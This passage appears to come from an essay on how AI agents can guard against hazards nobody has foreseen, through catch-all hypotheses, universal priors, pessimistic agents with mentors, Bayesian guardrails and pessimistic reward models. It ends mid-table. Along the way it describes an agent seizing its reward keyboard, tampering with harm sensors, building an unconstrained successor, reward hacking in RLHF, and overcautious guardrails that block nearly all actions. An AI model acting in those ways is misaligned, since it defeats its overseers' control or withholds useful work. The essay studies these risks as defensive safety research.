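One obvious fix is to add a fourth entry, "something else", and give it a probability of, say, 5 per cent. Philosophers call this a catch-all hypothesis, and some have used it to leave room for scientific theories that nobody has thought of yet.

To update on the puddle, the agent needs the probability of a puddle if the catch-all, "something else", is true, and that depends on what the something is. If the agent sets this probability at 0.001, the puddle leaves the probability of the catch-all at about 2 per cent. If it sets it at 0.5, the catch-all rises to 92 per cent. The agent knows nothing that favours either figure, so it can treat the same puddle as reassuring or alarming.

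Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all makes sense if it stands for every other way the world might be. To understand it, the agent would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, which it lacks. They prefer a more modest entry that covers whatever the agent suspects it has left out but cannot specify. For example, someone deciding whether to cycle to work can give a probability to "some unusual road incident" without having thought of a flock of swooping magpies.

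This modest version helps only an agent that suspects its list of possibilities is incomplete. Steele and Stefánsson think suspicion is reasonable when an action is unprecedented or a problem is unusually complex, especially if such situations have surprised the agent before.

### What happens to the old odds

Now suppose a chemist mentions the by-product before the batch starts. The agent has to make room for a new entry, and Karni and Vierø propose a rule for doing so. If P is the agent's probability before the discovery and P⁺ its probability afterwards, then for any two of the old possibilities A and B

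P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

If the agent assigns dissolved seals a probability of 10 per cent, the other probabilities shrink in proportion, from 90, 6 and 4 per cent to 81, 5.4 and 3.6. "Goes well" is still 15 times as likely as "overheats". Karni and Vierø call this rule reverse Bayesianism because it reverses a Bayesian update. If the agent later rules out dissolved seals, Bayes' rule restores the original probabilities.

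They derive the rule from assumptions about consistent choice and build the list of possibilities from what the agent can do and what can result. Each possible world assigns one outcome to every available action. With two actions (run at 80 degrees or at 81) and two outcomes (fine or overheated), there are 2² = 4 worlds. If the agent learns that the seals can fail, this third outcome adds five worlds, for a total of 3² = 9. If it instead discovers a third action, there are 2³ = 8 worlds, because each old world splits in two.

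Reverse Bayesianism does not determine how much probability the new entry should get, which is the number that matters most for a danger prior. The 10 per cent in the example was arbitrary, and 0.01 per cent or 60 per cent would also have satisfied the rule.

The part the rule does settle is also open to dispute. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. Suppose he puts 80 per cent on an affair, 15 per cent on a warm friendship and 5 per cent on a slight acquaintance. Then another friend suggests that the two may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, and he gives this 50 per cent. He halves the original three probabilities to make room, so the affair falls to 40 per cent. But people who plan a party together are presumably warm friends, so warm friendship rises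 to 7.5 + 50 = 57.5 per cent. The affair was more than five times as likely as the friendship and is now less likely, which breaks the rule even though he has done nothing irrational.

The odds shift because the new possibility overlaps with an old one, which often happens with hazards too. Dissolved seals might let coolant escape and cause overheating. If half of all seal failures did that, the probability of overheating would rise from 5.4 to 10.4 per cent, while the probability of a stalled pump would stay at 3.6 per cent.

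A weaker rule preserves the old odds only on the assumption that the new possibility is false. It gives the right answer about the party, since 80, 15 and 5 per cent are still reasonable if there is no party. But Steele and Stefánsson reject this rule too, using an example from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. Someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead, and you give "lands with Stonehenge up" 10 per cent. Under the weaker rule, heads and lion must remain equally likely if Stonehenge is false, so they get 45 per cent each. Tails would then have a probability of 55 per cent, so learning about the engravings would lead you to treat a fair coin as biased. The sensible answer is 50 per cent for heads, 40 for the lion and 10 for Stonehenge.

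Defenders of reverse Bayesianism could say that in such cases the agent first adds the new possibility without changing the old odds, then changes those odds through ordinary learning. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing happens after the discovery that could count as learning. They conclude that there is no general rule for which beliefs an agent should hold fixed when its list of possibilities grows. Reverse Bayesianism still works when the discovery has no bearing on the relative odds of the old possibilities. For instance, learning that your landlord may sell your flat shouldn't change the odds that the new neighbours are noisy.

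Others have tried to weaken the rule without giving it up. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allowed a discovery to eliminate some old possibilities as well as add new ones. In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2021) describes a patient who gives diseases A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor tells him that C comes in two variants, and that the tests rule out the second. The patient first has to divide C's 1/4 between the variants. If he divides it evenly, he removes the second variant's 1/8 and rescales the rest to 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for the remaining variant of C.

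A stays twice as likely as B however the patient divides C, but the other numbers depend on a choice he has no basis for. If he had thought nearly all cases of C were the second variant, A's probability would have ended up close to 2/3. Some evidence divides every old possibility, so none of them guarantees it. Piermont shows that the old beliefs then put almost no limit on the new ones, except that anything that had probability zero must stay at zero. He compares such evidence to a paradigm shift. The glassmaker's first news of radiation might well have been evidence of this kind, so the rules give the least guidance for the discoveries that would most change an agent's view of danger.

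### How likely a surprise is, and how bad

An agent can't estimate the risk of dissolved seals before it has heard of them, but it can ask how often surprises of any sort have come up. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies rules for doing this. After n observations of k different kinds, the probability that the next one is of a new kind is

(αk + θ) / (n + θ).

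The formula describes draws from an imaginary urn. The urn starts with one black ball, which stands for novelty and has weight θ. When the agent draws a known colour, it puts the ball back with another of the same colour. When it draws black, it puts the ball back with a ball of a new colour, of weight 1 − α, and more black, of weight α. Each surprise therefore makes further surprises more likely than drawing a known colour would.

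The reactor's log of 50 faults contained seven kinds. With θ = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability that the next fault is of a new kind is 4.5/51, or about 9 per cent. With α = 0, a version that goes back to Augustus De Morgan in 1838, it is 2 per cent. Good–Turing estimation gave 6 per cent for the same log. Schipper treats α and θ as part of the agent's own beliefs, which an observer could work out from its bets, so the formula organizes a prior about surprises without supplying one. The formula, like Good–Turing estimation, assumes that the next case resembles the earlier ones.

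To decide whether to act, the agent also needs a utility for "something else", a number for how good or bad it would be. Steele and Stefánsson discuss solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Suppose that over all the outcomes a policymaker can name, going ahead is better than holding back by 10 units on average, and that she puts 5 per cent on an outcome she can't name. Going ahead is worthwhile if

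0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × u > 0,

where u is how much better or worse the unnamed outcomes would be if she went ahead than if she held back. The break-even value of u is −190. She should go ahead if she expects surprises to be less bad than that, and hold back if she expects them to be worse.

If the policymaker's choices are consistent, an onlooker can learn something about u from them. If the policymaker prefers geoengineering on every outcome she can name and still decides against it, she must expect surprises to be very bad. This is useful to the onlooker, but the policymaker needs a value of u before she can choose.

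Karni and Vierø (2017), in *Awareness of unawareness*, show how a consistent chooser can have a utility even for consequences that are unimaginable and may not exist. Steele and Stefánsson take that utility to express how much the agent likes being surprised in general, and they object that surprises differ from one field to another. People go to film festivals partly because they hope to discover something they had never heard of. Major new technologies have more often had unforeseen effects that disrupted nature and society, so a policymaker has some reason to assign a negative utility to their unimaginable consequences.

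We can infer the sign of u from that reason, but little about its size. Suppose 20 past surprises caused an average of 5 units of harm each, and the next one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 10,000. That small chance adds 10 units to the expected harm, tripling it. Twenty cases are far too few to show whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or zero. The historical average is therefore a fair guide to ordinary surprises but not to the extraordinary ones that a danger prior mostly has to cover.

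Past surprises can also help an agent predict its own future opinions. Steele and Stefánsson argue that if an agent expects only to become more aware, its present probability for something should equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. Suppose engineers who first put the risk of a new process at 1 per cent have, on average, put it at 3 per cent once they understood the process better. An agent that expects its own estimate to change in the same way should start at 3 per cent.

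If an agent's current probability that a process will fail differs from the probability it expects to hold later, a bookmaker can exploit it. An agent that is sure its probability will rise from 1 to 3 per cent would now sell a ticket for 1 pound that pays 100 pounds if the process fails, then buy it back for 3 pounds, losing 2 pounds whatever happens. Steele and Stefánsson give a more careful version that works when the agent is unsure what its later probability will be. The argument assumes that the agent can forecast its opinions and that discovering a new hazard won't damage its judgement. An agent that can make such forecasts may correct for hazards it cannot name, but the forecasts still depend on past processes that resemble the new one.

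### A prior that leaves nothing out

Ray Solomonoff's universal prior avoids the problem of missing entries by putting every computable world on the list. For an agent, a world is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and produces observations and rewards, possibly with some randomness. As before, each extra bit of description halves the starting weight. The list includes a world in which a by-product dissolves the seals at 81 degrees. Its starting weight is tiny but not zero, so a puddle under the reactor can raise it by Bayes' rule, even if nobody had thought of the by-product beforehand.

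AIXI is Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent built on this prior. Before each action, it calculates the expected total reward of every plan it could follow in every computable world, then averages each plan's results across the worlds using their current weights. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes what happens, updates the weights and repeats the process. No computer can carry out this calculation, so theorists study AIXI as an ideal.

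The universal prior is excellent for prediction. If a computable rule generates a sequence of zeros and ones, the prior makes at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program for that sequence in wrong guesses. A few hundred mistakes over an endless sequence are tolerable in forecasting, but an agent facing a trap may not survive one.

A forecaster sees the next digit whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of the action it took. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the rewards of actions it takes, but not, in general, of those it doesn't take. For an untried action, it may have to rely on the weights it gave the possibilities at the start.

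A small change in those weights can reverse the agent's decision, even if the prior still includes every computable world. In an earlier example, the agent tried an unfamiliar action only if the chance of a trap was below one sixth. Suppose two worlds fit everything the agent has seen, and the one with the trap takes 3 more bits to describe in some general-purpose programming language. The trap world then has an eighth of the other's weight, so the chance of a trap is 1/9 and the agent tries the action. In another general-purpose language, where the gap is only 1 bit, the chance is 1/3 and the agent never tries it.

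### Building dogma into a universal prior

The extreme case of this is the dogmatic prior, under which any departure from a chosen policy probably leads to zero reward forever. Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy and any ε > 0, there is a universal prior that makes AIXI follow the policy as long as the policy's expected value exceeds ε.

With ε at 0.01, the world in which departing from the policy brings ruin gets 100 times the weight of all the agent's ordinary expectations combined, and following the policy never changes that ratio. A departure can bring a reward only if the threat of ruin is false, which has a probability of 1/101. Even if the agent otherwise expected the maximum reward of 1 forever after a departure, departing would be worth less than 0.01, so an agent whose policy is worth 0.5 stays with it.

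Requiring a reasonable language, meaning one that is easy to translate into and out of a standard one, would not reliably exclude such priors. Leike and Hutter calculated the lengths of the translators. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic language can run any program written in the original one with only 7 extra bits. Translating the other way requires a description of the policy, which is very short for "do nothing". Insisting on short translators would only move the problem to the choice of the standard language.

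A dogmatic prior does not have to make an agent cautious. If the chosen policy is "try every new action at the first opportunity", the agent will expect holding back to lead to ruin. In a game that gives a point for each correctly predicted digit, the policy can be to get only every third digit right, and AIXI will follow it and do worse than someone tossing a coin. A different prior, the indifference prior, gives an agent with a fixed lifespan no reason to prefer any action, so its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

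Leike and Hutter mention two exceptions, but neither gives an agent a useful fear of traps. An agent that cares only about its next reward ignores the threat of endless loss, whether the trap is real or imaginary. An agent whose planning horizon keeps growing will eventually learn to act optimally in worlds where it can always recover, but those worlds contain no traps. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, extends the dogmatic result to more classes of environments.

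A formal test of intelligence might not detect a dogmatic agent. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed scoring an agent by its average reward over all computable worlds, weighted by a universal prior. Leike and Hutter show that under some universal priors, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score. They also show that no policy does at least as well as another in every computable world and better in some, because for every policy there is a world that gives it high reward and its competitors low reward.

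They regard the languages behind these results as unnatural, and that seems right. An ordinary language would give little weight to a world that punishes every departure from doing nothing, or to a world that punishes doing nothing. But nobody has found a definition of "natural" that settles the matter. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find one by ranking languages by how easily each can imitate the others, but he found that no stable ranking exists.

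Forcing the agent to explore would overcome a dogmatic prior. But Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp, which explores this way, must take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent could instead explore less and plan for the worse worlds among those it finds plausible, but its prior would still determine which worlds it finds plausible.

A universal prior gives some probability to dissolved seals, to every other computable hazard, and to worlds in which a batch at 81 degrees brings endless reward. The agent's experience below 80 degrees rules out the worlds that don't match it. Among the remaining worlds, the designer's choice of language can set any balance between ruin and reward at 81 degrees, whether or not the designer intends it.

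## Pessimism about what has not been tried

An agent with a universal prior assigns some probability to a disaster at 81 degrees, but that probability may be too small to affect a decision based on average reward. A pessimistic agent judges each plan by its outcome in the worst world the agent still finds plausible, so one bad possibility can be enough to make the agent reject a plan. Economists use a similar rule, maximin, when they have a set of priors and no grounds for choosing among them. The protection pessimism gives depends on how improbable a world can be and still count as plausible.

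### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter designed an agent of this kind, with a mentor it can ask for help. At each step it does the following.

1. It ranks the possible worlds by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they hold more than a share β of the total.
2. It calculates how much reward each plan would bring in each of those worlds, and scores the plan by the lowest figure. It picks the plan with the highest score.
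3. It draws one world at random, according to the current probabilities, and one guess about how the mentor behaves. It calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
4. If the mentor's figure beats the plan's score by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also chooses if the plan's score is zero. Otherwise the agent follows its plan.

Suppose the agent gives four worlds probabilities of 70, 20, 8 and 2 per cent, and β is 0.95. It keeps the first three, which total 98 per cent. Running the reactor at 70 degrees is worth 0.5 in every world. Running it hotter is worth 0.7, except in the 8 per cent world, where it is worth nothing. Running hotter has the better average, about 0.64, but its worst case is 0, so the agent stays at 70 degrees. With β at 0.85, the agent would keep only the first two worlds and run the reactor hotter.

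Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, this agent does at least as well as its mentor and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. They assume that the true world is on the agent's list and that real rewards always stay above some small positive number. The result sets no limit on how long the agent may take to catch up.

The agent can also outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 1/2. The agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. Pessimism doesn't prevent this because both actions are familiar.

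### Why the mentor has to go first

The safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet, such as the first batch above 80 degrees. Under the theorem, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause E.

The proof uses a copy of the true world that behaves exactly like it until E happens, then gives zero reward forever. No observation before E can favour one world over the other, so if the copy starts with a fraction c_E of the true world's probability, it keeps that fraction as long as E has not happened.

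As long as the doomed copy is among the worlds the agent keeps, any plan that causes E scores zero. The agent therefore does not cause E, because it prefers any plan that scores above zero and lets the mentor decide if every plan scores zero.

The copy stays on the list if its probability is above 1 − β. Its probability is c_E times that of the true world, which can fall if the agent happens to see misleading evidence. But the chance that the true world's probability ever falls to a tenth of its starting value is at most one in ten, and the same holds for any other fraction. Write w(μ) for the probability the agent gives the true world at the start. The chance that the agent never causes the first E is then at least

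1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × w(μ)).

Suppose w(μ) is 0.01, and describing the doomed copy takes 20 more bits than describing the true world, so that c_E is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. To keep the chance of failure below 1 per cent, the designer needs

1 − β = 0.01 × 2⁻²⁰ × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻¹⁰.

The agent therefore has to plan for worlds with a probability of about one in ten billion. Even with a β of 0.999, the formula would put the upper limit on the chance of failure at about 10 million per cent, which is useless because no probability can exceed 100 per cent. Each additional bit in the description of E halves the permitted value of 1 − β.

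Cohen and Hutter point out that the factor w(μ) is less of a problem than it looks. If the mentor chooses every action at first, the agent can learn enough to give the true world a high probability before it acts alone. With w(μ) close to 1, the required value of 1 − β rises to about 10⁻⁸. But supervised practice doesn't improve c_E, because the true world and its doomed copy predict the same observations throughout it.

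In a forum post about the paper by Cohen and Hutter, Cohen gives "Everyone is probably about to be dead" as an example of an event that the designer doesn't have to define. The designer only needs an upper limit on how much computation it takes to recognize the event. The theorem also implies that such an event is useless to the agent as a means to another end, because every plan that includes it scores zero from then on.

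The theorem covers actions that cause E immediately. It can also be applied to slower harms by treating "taking an action that will probably cause E in the end" as an event, but recognizing that event may require far more computation. For example, an agent selling the first CFCs would have had to recognize, from what it had seen by 1930, that selling them would lead to ozone loss decades later.

### How useful a safe pessimist would be

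Cohen writes that he does not know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it acts alone and is less likely to do better than a human mentor.

Cohen and Hutter argue informally that a pessimistic agent could outperform its mentor. People often fail to notice patterns that, given what they have seen, are 99 per cent likely to be real, and a 99 per cent pessimistic agent could exploit them. This is plausible for β = 0.99, but the calculation above requires β = 0.9999999999, and far fewer patterns are that certain.

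Moderate pessimism may still help with a more specific danger, that an agent will seize control of its own rewards. Suppose people enter the agent's rewards on a keyboard. The agent might suspect that reward depends on whether the people are satisfied, or that it depends only on which keys someone presses. If it takes the second idea seriously, it has a reason to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that considers both ideas would try to satisfy the people instead, because seizing the keyboard scores badly if the first idea is true. This requires only that the agent finds both ideas reasonably probable, and Cohen expects a much lower β to be enough. Cohen and Hutter say that the argument motivates pessimism but does not settle the matter.

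### Golden handcuffs

The agent in Ebtekar and Cohen's "Golden Handcuffs" design gets a similar effect without searching for a worst world. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number the designer picks. Apart from this, the agent maximizes expected reward in the ordinary way. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it can gain very little from a new scheme and might lose L, so it prefers not to try one.

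The agent hands over to a mentor whenever the expected value of its best plan falls to −1 or below. With L at 999, a 0.2 per cent chance of permanent ruin is enough to trigger this, because even if everything else went perfectly the value would be

0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 999 = −1.

The agent's estimated chance of ruin comes from worlds much like Cohen and Hutter's doomed copies. Each combines a world that fits the agent's history with a short program that reads the history and halts at one particular moment, after which the reward is −L forever. The combined world also fits the history so far, and the shorter the added program, the more probable that world is. The agent therefore expects the most danger at moments with a low stopping complexity, such as the first batch above 80 degrees.

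If K(E) is the number of bits in the shortest program that recognizes E, the agent never causes E before a mentor does, provided that

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C).

C is a constant that depends on the programming language but not on E. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's bound, this condition leaves no chance of failure and does not involve the probability of the true world, so an agent needs no larger L in a very complicated world than in a simple one.

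The price is a larger number of hand-overs. Real rewards are never negative, so each step that passes without a loss counts against the worlds that predicted one. This limits how much probability of loss the agent can assign over its whole life. A hand-over needs a chance of loss of at least roughly 1 in L, so a larger L lets the same total produce more hand-overs. The expected number of hand-overs for safety is at most

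L / (1 − γ) × ln(1/w),

where w is the true world's starting probability and γ sets how much the agent cares about the future. At γ = 0.99 it looks roughly 100 steps ahead. The table uses this value, w = 0.01, and an illustrative C of 10.

| Bits needed to recognize E | Smallest safe L | Chance of immediate, permanent ruin that forces a hand-over | Limit on expected hand-overs for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
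| 10 | about 1 million | 2 in a million | about 480 million |
| 20 | about 1 billion | 2 in a billion | about 490 billion |
| 30 | about 1 trillion | 2 in a trillion | about 510 trillion |

Each extra bit doubles L and therefore the limit, and 20 bits is very little for a description of a catastrophe. At one step a second, the limit in the middle row would allow almost 16,000 years of mentoring. The real number of hand-overs may be far smaller, since this is only an upper limit, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

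The agent also hands control to its mentors for periods that start at random, to learn from them how to earn more reward. The chance of starting such a period at step t is t^(−1/3), which is 1 per cent at step one million. The periods slowly get longer. With γ at 0.99, a period that starts at step one million lasts about 230 steps. At that point, mentors still choose about 70 per cent of the actions. Their share falls to about 4 per cent after a trillion steps.

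This schedule lets Ebtekar and Cohen prove a regret bound, which Cohen and Hutter did not have. Over T steps, the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows no faster than about T^(2/3). If T is one million, T^(2/3) is 10,000, or 1 per cent of the steps, and the percentage shrinks as T grows.

That percentage leaves out the constants in the bound, and the main ones grow with the square of L. With a single mentor and the L from the table's middle row, the full bound rules nothing out until about 10⁵⁸ steps have passed. An agent could do much better than its bound, but the two theorems together don't show that one agent can be both safe against a 20-bit catastrophe and competent within any realistic time.

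### Blocking an action on the word of one theory

Pessimism can also work as a guardrail, a check that approves or rejects the actions another system proposes. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) explains this with a committee of wise people. Each member has a theory that fits the evidence, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could approve a harmful action if the member who is right is outnumbered. But if the committee goes by whichever member predicts the most harm, it can never underestimate the danger.

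In practice, theories differ in plausibility, so the guardrail excludes the least plausible ones. It ranks theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. It then uses the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories gives.

Suppose four theories have probabilities of 60, 30, 9 and 1 per cent, and α is 0.05. The guardrail keeps the first three, because the third accounts for about 9 per cent of their combined probability, which is above α. It drops the fourth, which accounts for only 1 per cent of the total. The chance of harm is 0.1 per cent under each of the first two theories, 40 per cent under the third and 90 per cent under the fourth. The weighted average is about 4.6 per cent, so a guardrail that used the average and tolerated 5 per cent would approve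 the action. The pessimistic guardrail uses the highest figure among the theories it kept, 40 per cent, and blocks the action.

Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability, the true theory stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − δ. If it stays, the true chance of harm is never higher than the guardrail's figure. If the prior probability and δ are both 0.01, α has to be below 0.0001.

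The bound fails if the true theory has zero prior probability, because then no α is small enough. In 1930 no chemist had a theory in which chlorine destroyed ozone. A committee of chemists would have approved CFCs unanimously, so deferring to its most worried member would not have helped. A universal prior would include the true theory, but if that theory's prior probability is tiny, α has to be tiny too, and the guardrail must take into account a vast number of far-fetched theories.

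Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. The agent learns how much each arm pays by pulling arms up to 25 times per game. The machine explodes if a payout goes above a certain level, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α near 0 rejected almost every action, and the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the theories.

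The agent in this test considers 1,024 sets of payouts and initially treats them as equally likely. A guarantee with δ at 1 per cent would require α below about one in 100,000, at the end of the range where the guardrail rejects almost everything. This result is rather discouraging, because the true theory was among those considered and the world was tiny. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as the first of their open problems, and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce it.

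The guardrail can also help if an agent learns to tamper with the instrument that records harm. Before any tampering, "harm has occurred" and "the instrument has recorded harm" fit the data equally well, so a guardrail with a low enough α keeps both theories. If the true theory counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

### Training pessimism into neural networks

No computer can run Ebtekar and Cohen's agent exactly, and Cohen and Hutter's can run only with very simple sets of worlds. Cohen suggested approximating the worst case with an adversary, a second program that takes the agent's plan and looks for a simple world that fits the past but in which the plan would turn out badly.

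In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed set of records and can't try actions itself. It tends to overrate actions missing from the records because it has no data to correct an overestimate. Conservative Q-learning, a method from 2020, applies pessimism by lowering the estimated value of such actions. But more pessimism isn't always better. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 experiment by Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

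Recent experiments apply the idea to language models. Developers train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then search for answers it scores highly. A thorough search finds answers that score well only because the reward model's predictions about them are wrong, a problem known as reward hacking.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses something close to Cohen's adversary. The reward model was trained to give low scores to the answers a search picked out, while still predicting the recorded human preferences. When the task was summarizing online posts, the chosen summaries beat human-written ones 39.2 per cent of the time, up from 32.0 per cent.

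Another method penalizes unfamiliar answers directly. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers to school maths problems. The network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, so its error measures novelty, and they subtract that error from the answer's score. They had a language model write 512 answers to each question and compared three ways of choosing one. The table gives the percentage of chosen answers that were correct.

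| Test | Reward score only | Score minus novelty penalty | Novelty penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| Harder maths (MATH-500) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three tests, although Yu and colleagues had trained the network only on the first. On the other two, the best method was to ignore the score and take the most familiar answer. This is good evidence for pessimism when a reward model can't score answers reliably. But familiar answers were often correct here because the language model already knew how to solve many of the problems, and a new kind of problem might need an unfamiliar answer.

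There is no agreed way to decide how large such a penalty should be. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several existing rules are special cases or approximations of one formula:

adjusted score = −b × ln(average of e^(−r/b)),

where r runs over the scores that might be right and b controls the pessimism. If three reward models score an answer 7, 7 and 1, a very large b gives their average, 5. At b = 10 the result is about 4.6, at b = 1 it is about 2.1, and as b approaches zero it falls to the worst score, 1. The formula makes the choice explicit, but someone still has to choose b.

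*Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that caution can increase reward hacking. The researchers trained a model at three levels of conservatism, meaning how closely it had to stick to its earlier behaviour, and then let it adapt to a learned reward. Their measure of reward hacking rose with conservatism, from 31 to 43 to 146. The evidence is weak because three results would fall in that order by chance one time in six, and measurements taken before the adaptation barely showed the proposed cause, a loss of variety in the more conservative models.

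A stronger objection concerns the common safeguard of keeping a language model close to a trusted earlier version that imitates people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show that this is unreliable if the trusted version is a Bayesian prediction of what a person would do. In a new situation, the predictor is unsure what the person would do, so it gives some probability to actions the person would never take, and a model can take those actions while staying close to the prediction. They instead propose the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do", under which doubt about what the person would do counts against an action.

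The language-model experiments show that networks can detect some kinds of unfamiliarity and use that information, but a mistake in these experiments results in only one bad summary or one wrong answer. Nobody has tested trained pessimism in situations where a single mistake leaves no chance of recovery.

### The price of treating all novelty as bad

The doomed copy that makes Cohen and Hutter's agent safe also prevents it from learning that a new action is harmless. The simple heating and cooling calculation earlier showed that the reactor would not run away until about 93 degrees. Suppose the agent knows this calculation and has confirmed it in every batch below 80. That evidence fits both the true world and the copy in which the theory holds up to 80 degrees and everything is ruined above that. The copy therefore stays one-millionth as probable as the true world, however much chemistry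 the agent learns.

A person would say that the calculation makes 81 degrees safer than adding an unknown catalyst. A sufficiently pessimistic agent treats the two actions alike if they are equally easy to describe. It waits for a mentor to act first, whether the new thing is a vaccine or a virus.

The agent may have to wait through many repetitions of an event. Ebtekar and Cohen also give a condition for each occurrence after the first. If the designer makes L just large enough to protect against a catastrophe that takes 30 bits to recognize, the agent leaves at least the first 37 occurrences of any 20-bit event to its mentors, even if the event is harmless. An L large enough to prevent complicated disasters therefore makes the agent slow to accept simple new events.

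Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more powerful or more adventurous mentors to let the agent do things that its present mentors can't, provided that someone can formally verify that the new mentors are safe. Safety already depends on the mentors never causing the bad event, and a mentor may take over in circumstances that other policies created and that it would never have entered itself. In 1930, the obvious mentor for a new refrigerant would have been Thomas Midgley, who helped develop CFCs without knowing that they damage the ozone layer.

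In a comment on the summary of Cohen and Hutter's paper, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubts that a method with no knowledge of what people value can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other techniques. The calculations above support his doubt. Reducing β or L lets the agent try more by dropping the least probable worlds, but one that correctly predicts a disaster at 81 degrees could be among them. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail can use a specific idea of harm, so a good theory could in principle clear a harmless new action. But it has the same difficulty with α, because "the theory holds, except above 80 degrees" is also a theory, and the guardrail must keep or drop it according to its prior probability.

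Finally, Ebtekar and Cohen warn that their agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor. If "builds another agent" has a short description, the theorem leaves the first such act to a mentor. But an agent that writes and runs programs every day has many precedents for writing another. A description that distinguishes a dangerous successor from an ordinary program may be long, and L would have to double for each bit of it.

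## Choosing by the worst case when no probabilities can be justified

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent plans for the worst plausible world, but it uses a single prior to decide which worlds are plausible. Sometimes nobody can defend any particular prior. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they have no grounds for assigning any. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, imagines an urn of 250 balls. You win $1,000 if you draw a blue ball and lose $1,000 if you draw a green one, but you don't know how many there are of each. You have no more reason to assume even odds than any others.

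An agent in this position can keep a set of priors. It works out each action's expected reward under every prior in the set, then follows the maximin rule by picking the action whose lowest expected reward is highest.

In the earlier choice, a familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, and an untried one gives 0.6, or 0 forever if it is a trap. Suppose these actions are running the reactor at 80 and at 81 degrees. The agent can't defend any one probability of a trap, but is satisfied that it lies between 1 and 30 per cent. At 30 per cent, the expected reward at 81 degrees is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which is less than 0.5, so the agent stays at 80. If the range stopped at 10 per cent, the lowest expected reward would be 0.54 and the agent would switch to 81. The lower end of the range doesn't affect the choice, so the agent doesn't need a single estimate, but it still has to decide the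 highest probability of a trap worth considering.

### Updating a set of priors

A single prior can also fail because the true world is not among the agent's hypotheses. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, gives the example of an agent that assumes a coin has some fixed bias and predicts each flip with Laplace's rule of succession. The results actually come in runs that double in length, starting with one head, two tails, four heads and eight tails. After the four heads, the agent has seen five heads in seven flips and gives heads a two-thirds chance on the next flip. The next eight flips are all tails. The agent makes much the same mistake at the end of every run, however many flips it has seen.

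Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses don't include the true world. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy let a hypothesis describe only part of the world, such as "every other digit is 0". The hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that fit the description, and the agent judges each plan by the distribution under which that plan does worst.

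This seems to allow for hazards that nobody has thought of, but it may not change the agent's choice. For example, a hypothesis about the reactor could be that heat follows the known law but the seals may do anything at any temperature. The worst case is then equally bad at 80 and 81 degrees, so the hypothesis doesn't affect the choice between them. To make the agent more careful at 81, someone has to add the assumption that the seals are reliable up to 80.

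Updating such a set takes some care. In an example from Diffractor and Kosoy, the agent sees a fair coin land, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. It has no probabilities for the two possible worlds, Copy and Reverse Heads. In Copy, it gets 1 for saying what the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In Reverse Heads, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Before the flip, two plans compare as follows.

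| Plan | Expected reward in Copy | Expected reward in Reverse Heads | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
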